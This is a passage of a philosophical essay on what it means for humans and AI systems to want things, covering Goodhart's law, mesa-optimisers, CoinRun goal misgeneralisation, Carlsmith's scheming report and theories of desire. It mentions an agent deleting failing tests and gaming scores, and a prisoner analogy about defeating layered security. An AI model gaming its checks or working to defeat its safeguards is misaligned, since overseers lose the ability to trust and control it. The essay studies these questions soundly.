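Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases, but asks when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. He uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and limited resources keep them from all rising together. True utility depends on every feature, while the proxy depends on only some. If someone maximizes the proxy, every feature it leaves out ends up at its minimum, because otherwise she could lower that feature a little more and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

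Suppose that true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, that neither can fall below zero, and that limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If both start at 3, total utility is 6. At first, happiness can rise without any loss of beauty, until it reaches about 3.58 and the total is 6.58. Raising happiness further requires reducing beauty, and the total falls. When happiness reaches its maximum of about 4.25, beauty is zero and the total is also 4.25. But if both had started at 2, the total would have risen slightly overall, from 4 to 4.25.

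The harm therefore depends on the starting point. Neth calls his condition Actual Balance. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that any possible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. He thinks it usually holds, because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. His result covers only the final outcome of maximising, so it doesn't show that using a step counter for a few months will hurt anyone. He suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, but concedes that it can be hard to tell when they do.

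Neth says this vindicates the idea that value capture is bad, but it applies most clearly to people who still have their richer values, because his model keeps true utility fixed while the proxy rises. If John now cares only about steps, the holiday went well by his present values. A critic who says it went badly has to appeal to what John used to want or, as Nguyen does, to what would make his life go better. It isn't obvious that either of these is what John really wants. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states as better or worse, possibly with gaps, rather than an exact utility function. But Steiner doubts that people have even one such ordering that is uniquely theirs.

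### Wants as parts of a model

Steiner asks how anyone knows that Goodhart's law is true. Much of the evidence consists of stories, and his main example is about dolphins whose trainers wanted a clean pool. The trainers gave them a fish for each piece of trash they brought, so the dolphins learned to hoard trash, tear it up and deliver it one scrap at a time. People who hear this story immediately form a simple model whose variables are the trash in the pool, the deliveries and the fish. In this model, the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. The story is an example of Goodhart's law only because people have already adopted this model. A complete record of the molecules in the pool would include no wants, and therefore no failure to get what someone wanted.

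On Steiner's view, wants are parts of the simplified models that people build of a physical system. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is very useful for air in a tyre but becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to turning into liquid. Physicists respond by learning where the law works, not by calling it a fiction or looking for the gas's true ideal law underneath. Similarly, "he prefers two bananas to one" can be a good description of a man over most of his life without being part of any complete theory of him.

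A preference is *competent* if attributing it makes behaviour much easier to predict across many contexts. The man's preference for two bananas is competent if it predicts what he does at different times of day, however the question is worded, and whichever arguments about bananas he has read first. If his choice changes with the wording, the preference is incompetent, even if he sincerely reports it. A preference can be competent even if it is never satisfied. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time may still complain, bargain and hope in ways that a preference for two explains. Competence also doesn't measure importance, since a person may be consistent about trivial things and confused about something he holds dear.

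Competent preferences can conflict. A desire for bacon and a desire to stay slim may both help predict the same man's behavior. But in many cases nearly all the evidence points one way, and Steiner calls such a competent preference *one-sided*. For example, assuming that the trainers wanted a clean pool predicts their behavior far better than assuming that they wanted a pool full of small scraps. He thinks the familiar examples of Goodhart's law seem clear because the people in them have one-sided preferences, so everyone can see what they failed to get.

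Steiner suggests measuring competence as the bits of prediction that a model gains over some period, minus the bits needed to state the model. In an invented example, an observer watches a woman make 100 choices between two options. With no idea what she wants, the observer needs one bit to record each choice, or 100 bits in all. If an attributed want predicts her choices correctly with frequency p, the observer needs only about 100 × H(p) bits, where H is the same function used to calculate the bits needed to record the wrong dots in Dennett's picture.

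An attribution that is right 90 percent of the time saves about 53 bits, since H(0.9) ≈ 0.47. One that is right 60 percent of the time saves about 3, since H(0.6) ≈ 0.97. If each attribution takes 20 bits to state, only the first is worth making, because it saves 33 bits overall while the second adds 17.

The answer depends on how long the observer watches. Over about 690 choices, the weaker attribution would also save its 20 bits, so the measure has to specify a period. The answer also depends on the language in which the observer states the attribution, which might take 10 bits or 40 in another language. The measure must also restrict which kinds of model may compete, because the most accurate model of a person might be a physical simulation in which she "wants" only to obey the laws of physics. Steiner therefore compares only models that describe people as agents with roughly human limitations,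 so that someone who fails to cure cancer doesn't count as preferring not to cure it. He admits that he cannot yet define this class of models precisely.

This is close to Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real, but Steiner is more concerned with what happens when something powerful acts on one of several equally good interpretations of a person.

### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual picture *Absolute Goodhart*. A person has True Values, an AI system learns a close approximation to them, and optimising the approximation drives the world into a state where the two diverge. Anyone building an AI to learn human values would then have to get it to learn the True Values almost exactly, without being able to observe them. In *Relative Goodhart*, an observer compares reasonable models of what people want with one another, not with True Values. The danger is that making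 the world extremely good according to one model often makes it bad according to the others.

The two pictures recommend different choices. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give an unusual meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. If one of the ten is the true model and nobody knows which, it makes sense to average their ratings, weighted by probability. With equal weights the unusual meal scores 101.8 and easily beats an ordinary dinner that all ten models rate at 7. Steiner thinks this is the wrong way to choose, because the models' disagreement shows that the meal lies outside the range where talk of this person's tastes means much. He would give the low ratings more weight and serve the ordinary dinner. In the last post of the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in the states where the models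 disagree, and he denies that some indescribable paradise is waiting there.

When models conflict in more ordinary cases, Steiner appeals to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should be inferred, weighed or changed. He likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but he clearly doesn't want an AI to conclude that he should stay at home forever eating sugar. He would also object to a system that settled every close moral question in favour of whichever answer produced more paperclips, even if he could find nothing wrong with any single answer. Meta-preferences can favour one description of a reluctant addict over another when both fit all of the addict's behaviour.

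Observers have to infer meta-preferences, like other preferences, from what people say and do. This makes the account circular, which Steiner acknowledges but considers acceptable. He also grants that the result may depend on where the inference starts. This is a real weakness, because two careful observers with different starting assumptions could ascribe different values to the same woman, and the account might give neither a reason to change their view.

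One commenter objected that Steiner had shown only that true values are hard to infer. Steiner had listed the choices that any observer of a person must make, including which physical system to study, how to resolve its inconsistencies and how to extend the results to new situations. The commenter agreed that no simple set of goals will predict a person perfectly and thought this uncontroversial, but said that a set of goals that predicts her well enough might still exist, however hard it is to find. The commenter added that warnings based on Goodhart's law don't depend on true values existing, because proxies are dangerous even in the best case, where such values exist. If they don't exist, the problem is at least as bad.

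Steiner replied that his main target was the naive picture in which people have a utility function and one judges an AI by comparing its results with that function. He wanted to know how to talk about an AI going wrong without assuming a unique standard of this kind. The commenter found this confusing, because Steiner seemed to call the picture false while arguing only that it was hard to use. The complaint is fair, since a list of difficult choices does not prove that every choice is equally good. *Goodhart: Endgame* contains a stronger reply. Steiner challenges anyone who believes in True Values to name a procedure for detecting them, say how it models people and why that is a good way to do it, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. He expects that even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave several answers open. There are proofs that behaviour alone does not settle a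 person's preferences, but Steiner does not prove his stronger claim about the brain.

Another commenter thought that nearly everything in the series could be said without an outside observer's models. In this view, people have many preferences, which conflict more often in unfamiliar situations. A woman deciding whether to kill one person to save five wants to save lives and also wants not to kill. Steiner accepted the rewording but not the idea that each preference belongs to a separate agent inside her. He pictures something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions of one person, most of which don't bargain with each other any more than different models of a thermostat do.

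### What the account implies about machines

Steiner writes mainly about human wants and how an AI might learn them, but his measure can be applied to any system that behaves in a regular way. Attributing a want to a thermostat adds nothing, because one short mechanical rule already describes what it does. A full description of the CoinRun agent's network, by contrast, would be enormous. "It goes right and avoids whatever would kill it" is short, and it holds whether or not the coin has moved. "It wants the coin" works equally well in the training levels but badly outside them. The first attribution is more competent because it holds more widely, though nobody has checked it in a game where the level runs upwards.

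Some attributions of wants are safe only because the system has few options. An AI that learns to maximise its score in the Atari game Breakout also plays the game well, and Steiner points out that it can never leave the limited setting in which score and good play go together. An observer who says it wants to play well is therefore unlikely to be wrong. An agent that can run commands and edit files has many more ways to get a high score without doing its task well, so its developer should expect to find more often that a want she attributed to it holds only within a limited range.

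Steiner also discusses Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code by predicting it. He denies that it had True Values. It was trained to minimise prediction errors and learned a mixture of human preferences, biases and habits, so an observer might need several attributions for it, each competent over part of its behaviour. Developers have since trained coding agents to succeed at whole tasks as well as to predict text, so a single attribution may cover more of their behaviour.

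When applied to machines, the account is weakest where it relies on meta-preferences. If two descriptions of a woman fit equally well, she can say which one she accepts, and her answer counts. The CoinRun agent has no view of how anyone should describe it. A language model can say how it would like people to understand it, but the observer has to check whether this preference is competent. If the model's statement changes with the wording of the question, it fails the same test as the bananas. Without meta-preferences, the choice between equally good descriptions depends on what the observer needs. A developer deciding whether to leave her agent alone with a live database would be sensible to give most weight to the least flattering description that still fits.

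Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between two parts of the CoinRun network that its behaviour alone would not have revealed. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin had no detectable effect on them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the character reached it, but the actor kept the character running straight through. A Goodhart-style account need not include the critic, which has no influence on the moves after training. Anyone who thinks wanting depends on a system's internals has to decide whether the agent's goal was in the actor, the critic or neither.

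## The internal view: to want is to have a goal inside that selects actions

On the internal view, the CoinRun agent's goal could only be in the actor, the part of the network that chooses its moves. The actor has a goal only if something in it represents an outcome, such as being at the far right of the level, and helps it choose moves that lead to that outcome. If training has only given the actor a habit of running right and jumping at obstacles, on this view the agent wants nothing, even if its behavior looks purposeful.

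### Searching for what scores well

The best-known version of this requirement comes from machine learning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or actions, for ones that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. An objective function is a rule that gives each possibility a number. If P is the set of plans and O is the objective function, a perfect optimiser would find

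p* = arg max O(p), for p in P,

which is the plan with the highest score. A real one may have to settle for a good plan.

A car's route planner is an everyday example of an optimiser, since it compares many routes to the airport and picks the fastest. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser. Its designer did the optimising by searching through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Most networks that classify images are like the cap. Training has made their errors rare, but they don't search for anything themselves.

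Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so two systems with identical behaviour can differ in this respect. Hubinger and colleagues contrast the objective inside an optimiser with a *behavioural objective*, which is whatever a perfect observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Arguably everything has one of these, because an observer can always write down the rule

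R(a) = 1 if a is what the system in fact does, and 0 otherwise.

A brick maximises this rule perfectly, but we learn nothing from knowing that. It poses the same problem as Dennett's lectern. Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing a desire to it doesn't help us predict anything new. Hubinger and colleagues would exclude it because it does no internal search.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote the definition to study risks from AI, not to say what the English word "want" means, though they do use the word "goal" for what a system optimises for. They were mainly interested in trained systems. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's numerical settings to improve its score on an objective the programmers chose, so it is itself an optimiser. It might produce a network that also runs a search of its own, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*. The network's objective could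 then differ from the programmers', because training keeps whatever scores well in the training environment.

### Optimised for, or optimising for

Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's coauthors, explains the same idea more informally in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). He distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Bottle caps are optimised for holding water but don't optimise for anything. Humans do have goals, but evolution optimised them for replication, which is mostly not one of those goals. If it were, he points out, many more people would donate sperm and eggs.

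The same gap can occur in a trained agent. Mikulik imagines one that earns reward by reaching the exit door of a maze. The door is red in every training maze, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. The trainers then stop the agent's learning and put it in new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. The agent may ignore the red objects and reach the blue door as skilfully as before. It may break down, twitching or walking into walls. Or it may find its way to a red object in every maze.

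An agent that breaks down has lost its skills, so it gives no evidence about its goal. But an agent that reliably reaches blue doors and one that reliably reaches red objects seem to have different goals, even though they are equally skilful and had the same reward. Mikulik concludes that, if talk of an agent's goals means anything, they depend on its policy and not on its reward. He also points out that the network chooses each action without access to the reward signal, which the training algorithm uses only between actions to adjust the network. He argues that an agent cannot pursue something it has no access to, so it can at most pursue a learned representation of the reward.

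This doesn't show that trained agents never pursue reward. A novelist can pursue posthumous fame, though she will never experience it, because she has an idea of it. An agent with an idea of reward could pursue reward in the same way.

### Why look inside

A follower of Dennett can accept everything in the maze story. The two skilful agents would have behaved differently during training if someone had painted a door blue, so they had different dispositions all along. On this reading, the story shows only that behaviour in a narrow range of conditions can mislead an observer, as Goodhart-style accounts also hold. Holders of the internal view therefore need another reason to look inside the agent.

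One reason for the internal view is that systems can try and fail. Suppose a beginner at chess loses her queen on the sixth move. From the move alone, an observer can't tell whether she wanted to win and played badly or wanted to lose the queen and played perfectly. If he could see that she had pictured a position three moves ahead, liked it and overlooked a bishop, he would know that she was trying to win.

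Dennett would lower his estimate of her rationality, but he can do so only because he already has some idea of what she is likely to want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, like jbkjr, doubts that observers have any such idea about a large neural network. He also rejects the economist's approach of describing an agent by a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. He therefore prefers to define agency by how a system thinks.

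Developers also have a practical reason to care about an agent's internal goals. They can't train and test it in every situation it will meet, so checking its performance isn't enough, and they need to know which of the many goals that fit its training it actually has. Mikulik also thinks that understanding how a system makes decisions explains more than generalising about what it does. But he concedes that nobody has a good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise.

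Ngo considers the definition by Hubinger and colleagues a promising start, with two faults. It isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also puts gradient descent, which only makes local improvements, in the same class as a person who plans. He proposes six abilities that together make a system goal-directed:

- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
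- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it judges these plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

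Each ability comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A route planner that sends drivers around a traffic jam is consequentialist to a limited extent. A very advanced physics model might lack self-awareness because its picture of the world leaves out the model itself. People are not fully coherent when they are in conflict with themselves, and not fully consequentialist when they keep a promise regardless of the result.

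Ngo drew up his list to work out when an AI might seek power, and he doesn't claim it is complete. It suits that purpose better than it suits the question of wanting. A dog waiting beside its bowl has very little of the scale or planning on the list, yet few people doubt that it wants its dinner.

More recently, Ngo (2026) suggests in *On Goal-Models* that a goal is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function has to give a number to every possible state of the world, so it usually depends on a few simple features. An architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together. She may be unable to score all the buildings that fall short of it, or to say how she would trade a chance of one for a chance of another, but she keeps moving the design closer to what she has in mind.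 Ngo compares her to a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

Ngo thinks this picture fits best when the goal is close. It fits less well for a high school student who wants to run a major company, because the student must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is. But if he is roughly right, a system can have an internal goal without the scored search that Hubinger and colleagues require.

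### Sentences, plans and habits

A goal inside a system can be a sentence the system consults, a learned representation it uses in planning, or only a set of habits that together tend towards one result.

A goal written as a sentence is the easiest kind to check. The developer whose agent deletes failing tests can open its notes, change "make every test pass" to "stop if a test still fails after three attempts", and see whether the agent stops. If its behaviour stays the same, the note was not guiding it.

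Even a note that does guide the agent cannot do so by itself. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, distinguishes rules that a system represents from rules that it executes. In his example, a program for repairing appliances may store the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" in its memory, where it can look the rule up. Or the rule may be one of the program's own instructions, which the system just carries out. A system that had only stored rules would never do anything, because nothing would carry them out. Likewise, the agent's note affects its behavior only because training has given the agent a tendency to follow such notes, and that tendency is not written in any note.

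Cummins applies the distinction to a remark that Dennett had reported. The designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the rival stated any such thought. Cummins describes several ways this could happen:

- The program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain positions. These positions usually occur early, when that piece is the queen, so the program sets itself the goal of bringing out the queen.
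- The program considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in an opening, so it turns to the queen too soon.
- The program executes a built-in instruction to bring the queen out early but doesn't represent the instruction. In the same way, a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, without representing a rule about stretching.
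- Good opponents regularly create positions in which only the queen can protect the program's knights. Here, Cummins remarks, the goal belongs to the opponent.

An opponent could predict an early queen move in all of these cases by supposing that the program wants to make one. Cummins agrees that such descriptions are useful, but he objects to using them without asking how they relate to what the system represents. Only the program in the first case has a state that means "bring out the queen". The programs could also behave differently against weak opponents. One that moves its queen only to rescue its knights might leave it on its starting square, while one with the built-in instruction would bring it out against anybody.

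It is harder to find a goal that a network has learned to represent and uses in planning. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a learning agent that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures, represented in its own internal code. Its designers built in this ability, but a flexible enough network might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. The goal would not be written out anywhere in such a network, so researchers would have to infer it from patterns of activity, as some have recently tried to do in experiments on AI models.

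In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts clean and messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed mind divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its picture of the world and its reasoning about means. Changing the goal in the slot would redirect the whole engine. In a messy mind, goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires triggered by particular circumstances, so it is hard to separate the mind's final goals from its means, abilities and beliefs.

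Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, and often do it decently on the first attempt. But a man may have no desire for a cookie until he walks past the jar, and then reach in without deciding to.

Capable AI systems could be messy too. A trader with good instincts about bonds will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts would fail him with cryptocurrencies. Any mind with limited resources and experience faces this trade-off between instinct and explicit reasoning, so more explicit reasoning will not always improve its performance.

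In a messy mind, what someone wants also affects how well he does things. Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because he will be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. Turning Bob into Fred would require changing his attention, feelings and habits as well as his goal.

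### Must the goal be explicit?

If messy minds can want things, the definition by Hubinger and colleagues is too strict to define wanting. Matthew Barnett objects in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that most human optimisation is implicit. Humans would therefore fail the definition, although they were supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimiser. A person looking for lunch considers a few places at most, because habit has already excluded the rest. Barnett also points out that a simple network could collect keys in a game of keys and chests by always heading for the nearest one, without searching through plans.

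Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* adds plants and guided missiles to the awkward cases. A plant achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings, but it doesn't seem to contain a representation of a target. A missile may track its target's position, but it probably calculates its course from a formula rather than by comparing alternatives.

A commenter on Barnett's post used a story about three prisoners to argue that explicit goals matter. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans to escape, but would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning and working on his escape. Five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time would hold Carol with 99.999 percent probability, because she could leave only if all five happened to fail together by chance. Bob, like Alice, will try to make all five fail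 at once, so the prison's architect has to worry more about his one hour of planning than about the other 23.

The story is a good argument that explicit goals are dangerous, even in a system that consults them only occasionally, but a weaker argument that wanting requires them. Bob still wants to escape while eating breakfast, and most people would say that Carol would like to be free too.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. Mikulik reads "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness, and would worry just as much about a system that pursued the wrong goal competently but not optimally. Holders of the internal view can therefore drop the search requirement and ask only that some state of the system represent an outcome and help select actions, even if that state is spread widely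 through the system.

Even this requirement may be too strict. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a Google DeepMind researcher who studies how language models work inside, discusses *tacit* representation, in which the workings of a whole system embody something that no part of it explicitly represents. One reader of the essay concluded that the goals of AI agents are probably tacit, which would make them much harder to find. Dennett had similarly thought that the flexibility of natural minds comes from enormous amounts of activity that isn't "for" anything at first and later takes on small roles in many processes.

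If tacit goals count, the internal view may amount only to the claim that a system's workings cause its behaviour, which nobody denies. A sensible test for a goal is whether one change would redirect many actions. When the woman walking to the shop for milk learns that there is a full bottle in her fridge, she turns round, puts away her purse and stops worrying about closing time. Everything she stopped doing had depended on one goal, even if that goal was spread across millions of cells. If an engineer had to retrain each of an agent's habits separately to make it aim at something else, the "goal" would be only an observer's summary of those habits.

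### Saying what an inner state represents

If researchers find a state that guides a system's actions, they still have to say what it represents. *what the hell is a representation anyway*, an essay on what philosophy can offer people who study the insides of AI models, distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as a pattern of activity in a network, and the content is what it represents.

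Suppose a researcher found a pattern in the CoinRun actor that grew stronger towards the end of each level and steered the character there. She would have found a vehicle, but its content might be "the wall", "the far right" or "the place where levels end", since all three fit the training levels. To choose between them, she would have to rearrange the levels, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, and see when the pattern responded.

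Dennett would expect this need for interpretation, given his view of inner representations. He also warns against modeling all desires on stored sentences. People sometimes put a want into words and then want those words to come true, but these are special cases. The *language of thought* hypothesis holds that the brain has a sentence-like state for each belief and desire. Dennett expects some loose version of it to prove correct, but thinks the main argument for it is that nobody has yet imagined a plausible alternative in any detail.

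The DeepMind researcher also holds that representations get their meaning from their functions, and points out that the opposite view leads to a regress. If a network understands walls by activating a "wall" unit, we can ask how the unit understands walls. Some critics go further and deny that anyone can objectively measure a system's goals from its behaviour or its internal states.

A defender of the internal view can accept that content needs interpretation but deny that structure does. Engineers can test whether a system compares alternatives before it acts, or whether changing one state redirects many of its actions. Block's conversation machine, for example, does not compare alternatives. Experiments can also narrow down the content, because a researcher who alters an internal pattern can see how the agent's actions change, which she could not learn by only watching it from outside.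 Several descriptions of the content may still fit the results, but there should be fewer than if she had only the agent's behaviour to go on.

The car's route planner raises a different problem for the internal view. It stores a destination, compares routes and scores them by time, so it meets even the strict definition by Hubinger and colleagues. Typing in a new address changes everything it does next. Yet hardly anyone would say that it wants to get to the airport. A defender of the internal view could reply that it does want this in a very thin sense, or that it lacks most of Ngo's six abilities. But an engineer could give it longer plans and a model of its own place in the world, and many people would still feel that something was missing. If the car breaks down on the motorway, the planner calculates a later arrival time but doesn't get upset the way a passenger with a flight to catch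 does.

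## Theories on which desire is more than a tendency to act

On some theories, something like the passenger's distress is part of wanting. On others, it often accompanies wanting, but a being could want things without it.

The usual starting point is the dispositional theory, whose best-known defence is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). On his view, a woman's desire for tea is her tendency to do whatever she believes will get her some. She may also enjoy the thought of tea and keep coming back to it, but these are only side effects of that tendency. Smith argues from how beliefs and desires relate to the world. A belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, whereas a person whose desire doesn't match the world tries to change the world. Anyone with a goal is in a state of the second kind, and Smith holds that every such state is a desire. It follows that people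 never act for a reason without a desire.

Smith is willing to include hopes and wishes under the broader term "pro-attitudes". A lecturer whose notes appear on MIT OpenCourseWare thinks Smith needs to be careful, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, it is trivially true that every action has a desire behind it, and we learn very little from the theory.

### The man who turns on radios

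In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who tries to turn on a radio whenever he sees one that is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his actions are deliberate. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but will stay out if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. He feels no pull towards turning them on.

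This man fits the dispositional theory perfectly, yet many people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Quinn himself said he was not sure whether the disposition was a desire. His argument was about reasons, and he claimed only that the disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach.

Smith (2012), in *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action*, still defends the view that desire is a disposition to behave in certain ways. According to Smithies and Weiss, Smith replies to Quinn that people who are disposed to bring something about generally also like it when it happens, and the radio man doesn't. A dispositional theorist can therefore say that the radio man does want the radios on, and that he seems bizarre because he lacks the liking that normally goes with wanting. This is a reasonable explanation, but it commits the theorist to saying much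 the same about a machine that pursues a result on the basis of something like beliefs and has no feelings about it.

Other cases suggest that the theory also leaves some desires out. A man may wish he had never been born, or want a committee to decide in his favour whatever he does. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (Dealy 2024) describes Patrick, an alligator lover who believes that an extremely reliable predictor spared an alligator's life if and only if she foresaw rain in Bangkok tomorrow. Patrick wants it to rain in Bangkok, though he can't affect the weather there and will never learn whether it rained. Smith's defenders can reply that these are mere wishes, or that Patrick would act if he thought he could make it rain.

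A different problem comes from the case of a nervous tennis player. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself makes him do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers respond by defining a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce certain actions. Causing double faults is not the function of the player's belief, so he doesn't want to double-fault. On this view, whether the radio man has a desire depends on how he acquired his disposition. The same would be true of an AI agent, whose training might have given its internal states functions.

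### What else wanting might involve

According to one theory, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind partly by imagining creatures that can feel but cannot act. A creature that loved sunshine but could do nothing to get it would still seem to want sunny days.

Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, says that desire requires both action and feeling. A woman who wants something will do what she believes can bring it about, and her mood will change with how likely she thinks it is. For example, she may feel some pleasure when it seems more likely. The radio man doesn't meet the second condition. Taken literally, though, the first condition is too strict, because it also implies that Janet, who craved a mango but stayed at home, didn't want one.

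Smithies and Weiss tie desire to how a person feels about a prospect, rather than to the pleasure he gets if it comes about. A man may long for retirement and then find it dull, or dread a party and enjoy it. Smithies and Weiss hold that a *basic* desire, one that doesn't rest on any further reason, is a disposition to feel attracted to a thing or averse to its absence. The disposition can last while the feeling comes and goes, so a woman who hates tomatoes still wants to avoid them at the salad bar while her mind is on a conversation. Someone who takes cod liver oil for her joints needn't feel attracted to the oil, because her desire for it rests on her aversion to pain and her belief that the oil helps.

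They argue that basic desires give people reasons to act. If the radio man asked himself why he was doing this, he would find nothing in its favour, so he has no reason to do it and therefore no desire. The argument depends on the premise that basic desires always supply reasons. An observer who ascribes desires to predict behaviour, like Dennett's, does not need that premise.

Two other proposals concern how things look to the person who wants them. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to want something is for it to *appear* good, much as a face can look like a famous person's. Cigarettes can still appear good to a smoker who firmly believes that they are bad. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light and directs her attention to considerations in its favour. Both proposals explain what the radio man lacks.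 But a rat seems to want to get away from a cat, and it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. Scanlon's account is also narrow, because desire draws attention to more than considerations in favour of what is wanted. A woman who wants her football team to win notices news of the match and people discussing it, as well as reasons for hoping that they win.

Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, suggests that the two sides are partly using one word for two things. He borrows a story from Justin Gosling about a man who longs to go for a country walk after a morning's work. When a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on him, he goes to see the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He will say he didn't want to make the visit at all. A listener could object that he must have wanted to make it more than he wanted the walk, since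 nobody forced him. Heathwood thinks both are right, because they are using "want" in different senses.

In the *behavioural* sense of "want", a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, and what he would choose first is by definition what he wants most. In the sense of *genuine attraction*, he wants what appeals to him, and the more it appeals to him, the stronger the desire. He can voluntarily do something he has no desire to do only if "desire" is meant in the second sense. Derek Parfit briefly argues that "want" is ambiguous in some such way, because one friend can sensibly tell another, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do", if she would rather do what the other wants.

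If Heathwood is right, the radio man wants to turn on radios in one sense of "want" but not in the other, and there is nothing more to dispute until someone explains why it matters whether he wants to.

### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder, and later Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder together, define desire in terms of reward learning. When an outcome is better than expected, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the tendencies that led to that outcome. On the reward theory, a creature intrinsically desires an outcome if its representation of that outcome helps to drive this kind of learning. For example, a rat desires food if its representation of food in its mouth makes it more likely to repeat what it has just done.

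Schroeder looks for the common cause of the things people associate with desire, such as action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. He thinks neuroscientists have found it in the reward system, and he identifies desire with what that system does. In the same way, we can define water as H₂O without mentioning that it is wet.

One advantage is that the strength of a desire can stay constant while its effects vary. A father may do more for his daughter when he is cheerful and awake than when he is gloomy and half asleep, but presumably he wants her to do well just as much in both states. A theory that identifies the desire with his dispositions to act, or with his feelings, has trouble accounting for this.

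The disadvantage is that, on this theory, a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or tending to seek them, provided that its representation of sunshine drives learning. Critics find this very hard to believe. The theory's implication for the radio man is also surprising, because it depends on whether seeing a radio come on would reinforce whatever he had just done, which Quinn never mentioned. If it would, then he wants radios on even if he feels nothing; otherwise, he has only an elaborate habit.

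Carolyn Morillo concluded that the dopamine signals in this same reward system *are* episodes of pleasure, and that these episodes are desires. Experiments on rats count against her view. In 1998 the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported on rats injected with a toxin that kills the cells supplying dopamine. The rats had lost up to 99 percent of the dopamine in two brain regions important for reward. Such rats will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. The researchers put sweet or bitter solutions directly into the rats' mouths and scored their reactions. Healthy rats stick out their tongues and lick at sugar, and gape at bitter quinine. The rats with depleted dopamine did the same. They also came to react with disgust to a sweet taste after the researchers paired it with nausea, as healthy rats do.

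Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels went to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice but showed no sign of liking it more. These mice are a little like the radio man, although they presumably still enjoyed the reward.

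Berridge puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because he uses them in special senses. "Liking" is a reaction that may occur without conscious pleasure, and "wanting" is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by the word. The experiments therefore don't settle whether the starving rats desire sugar. They do show that pursuing food and reacting to its taste depend on different mechanisms, so a theorist who treats the two as one thing has to explain why one can occur without the other.

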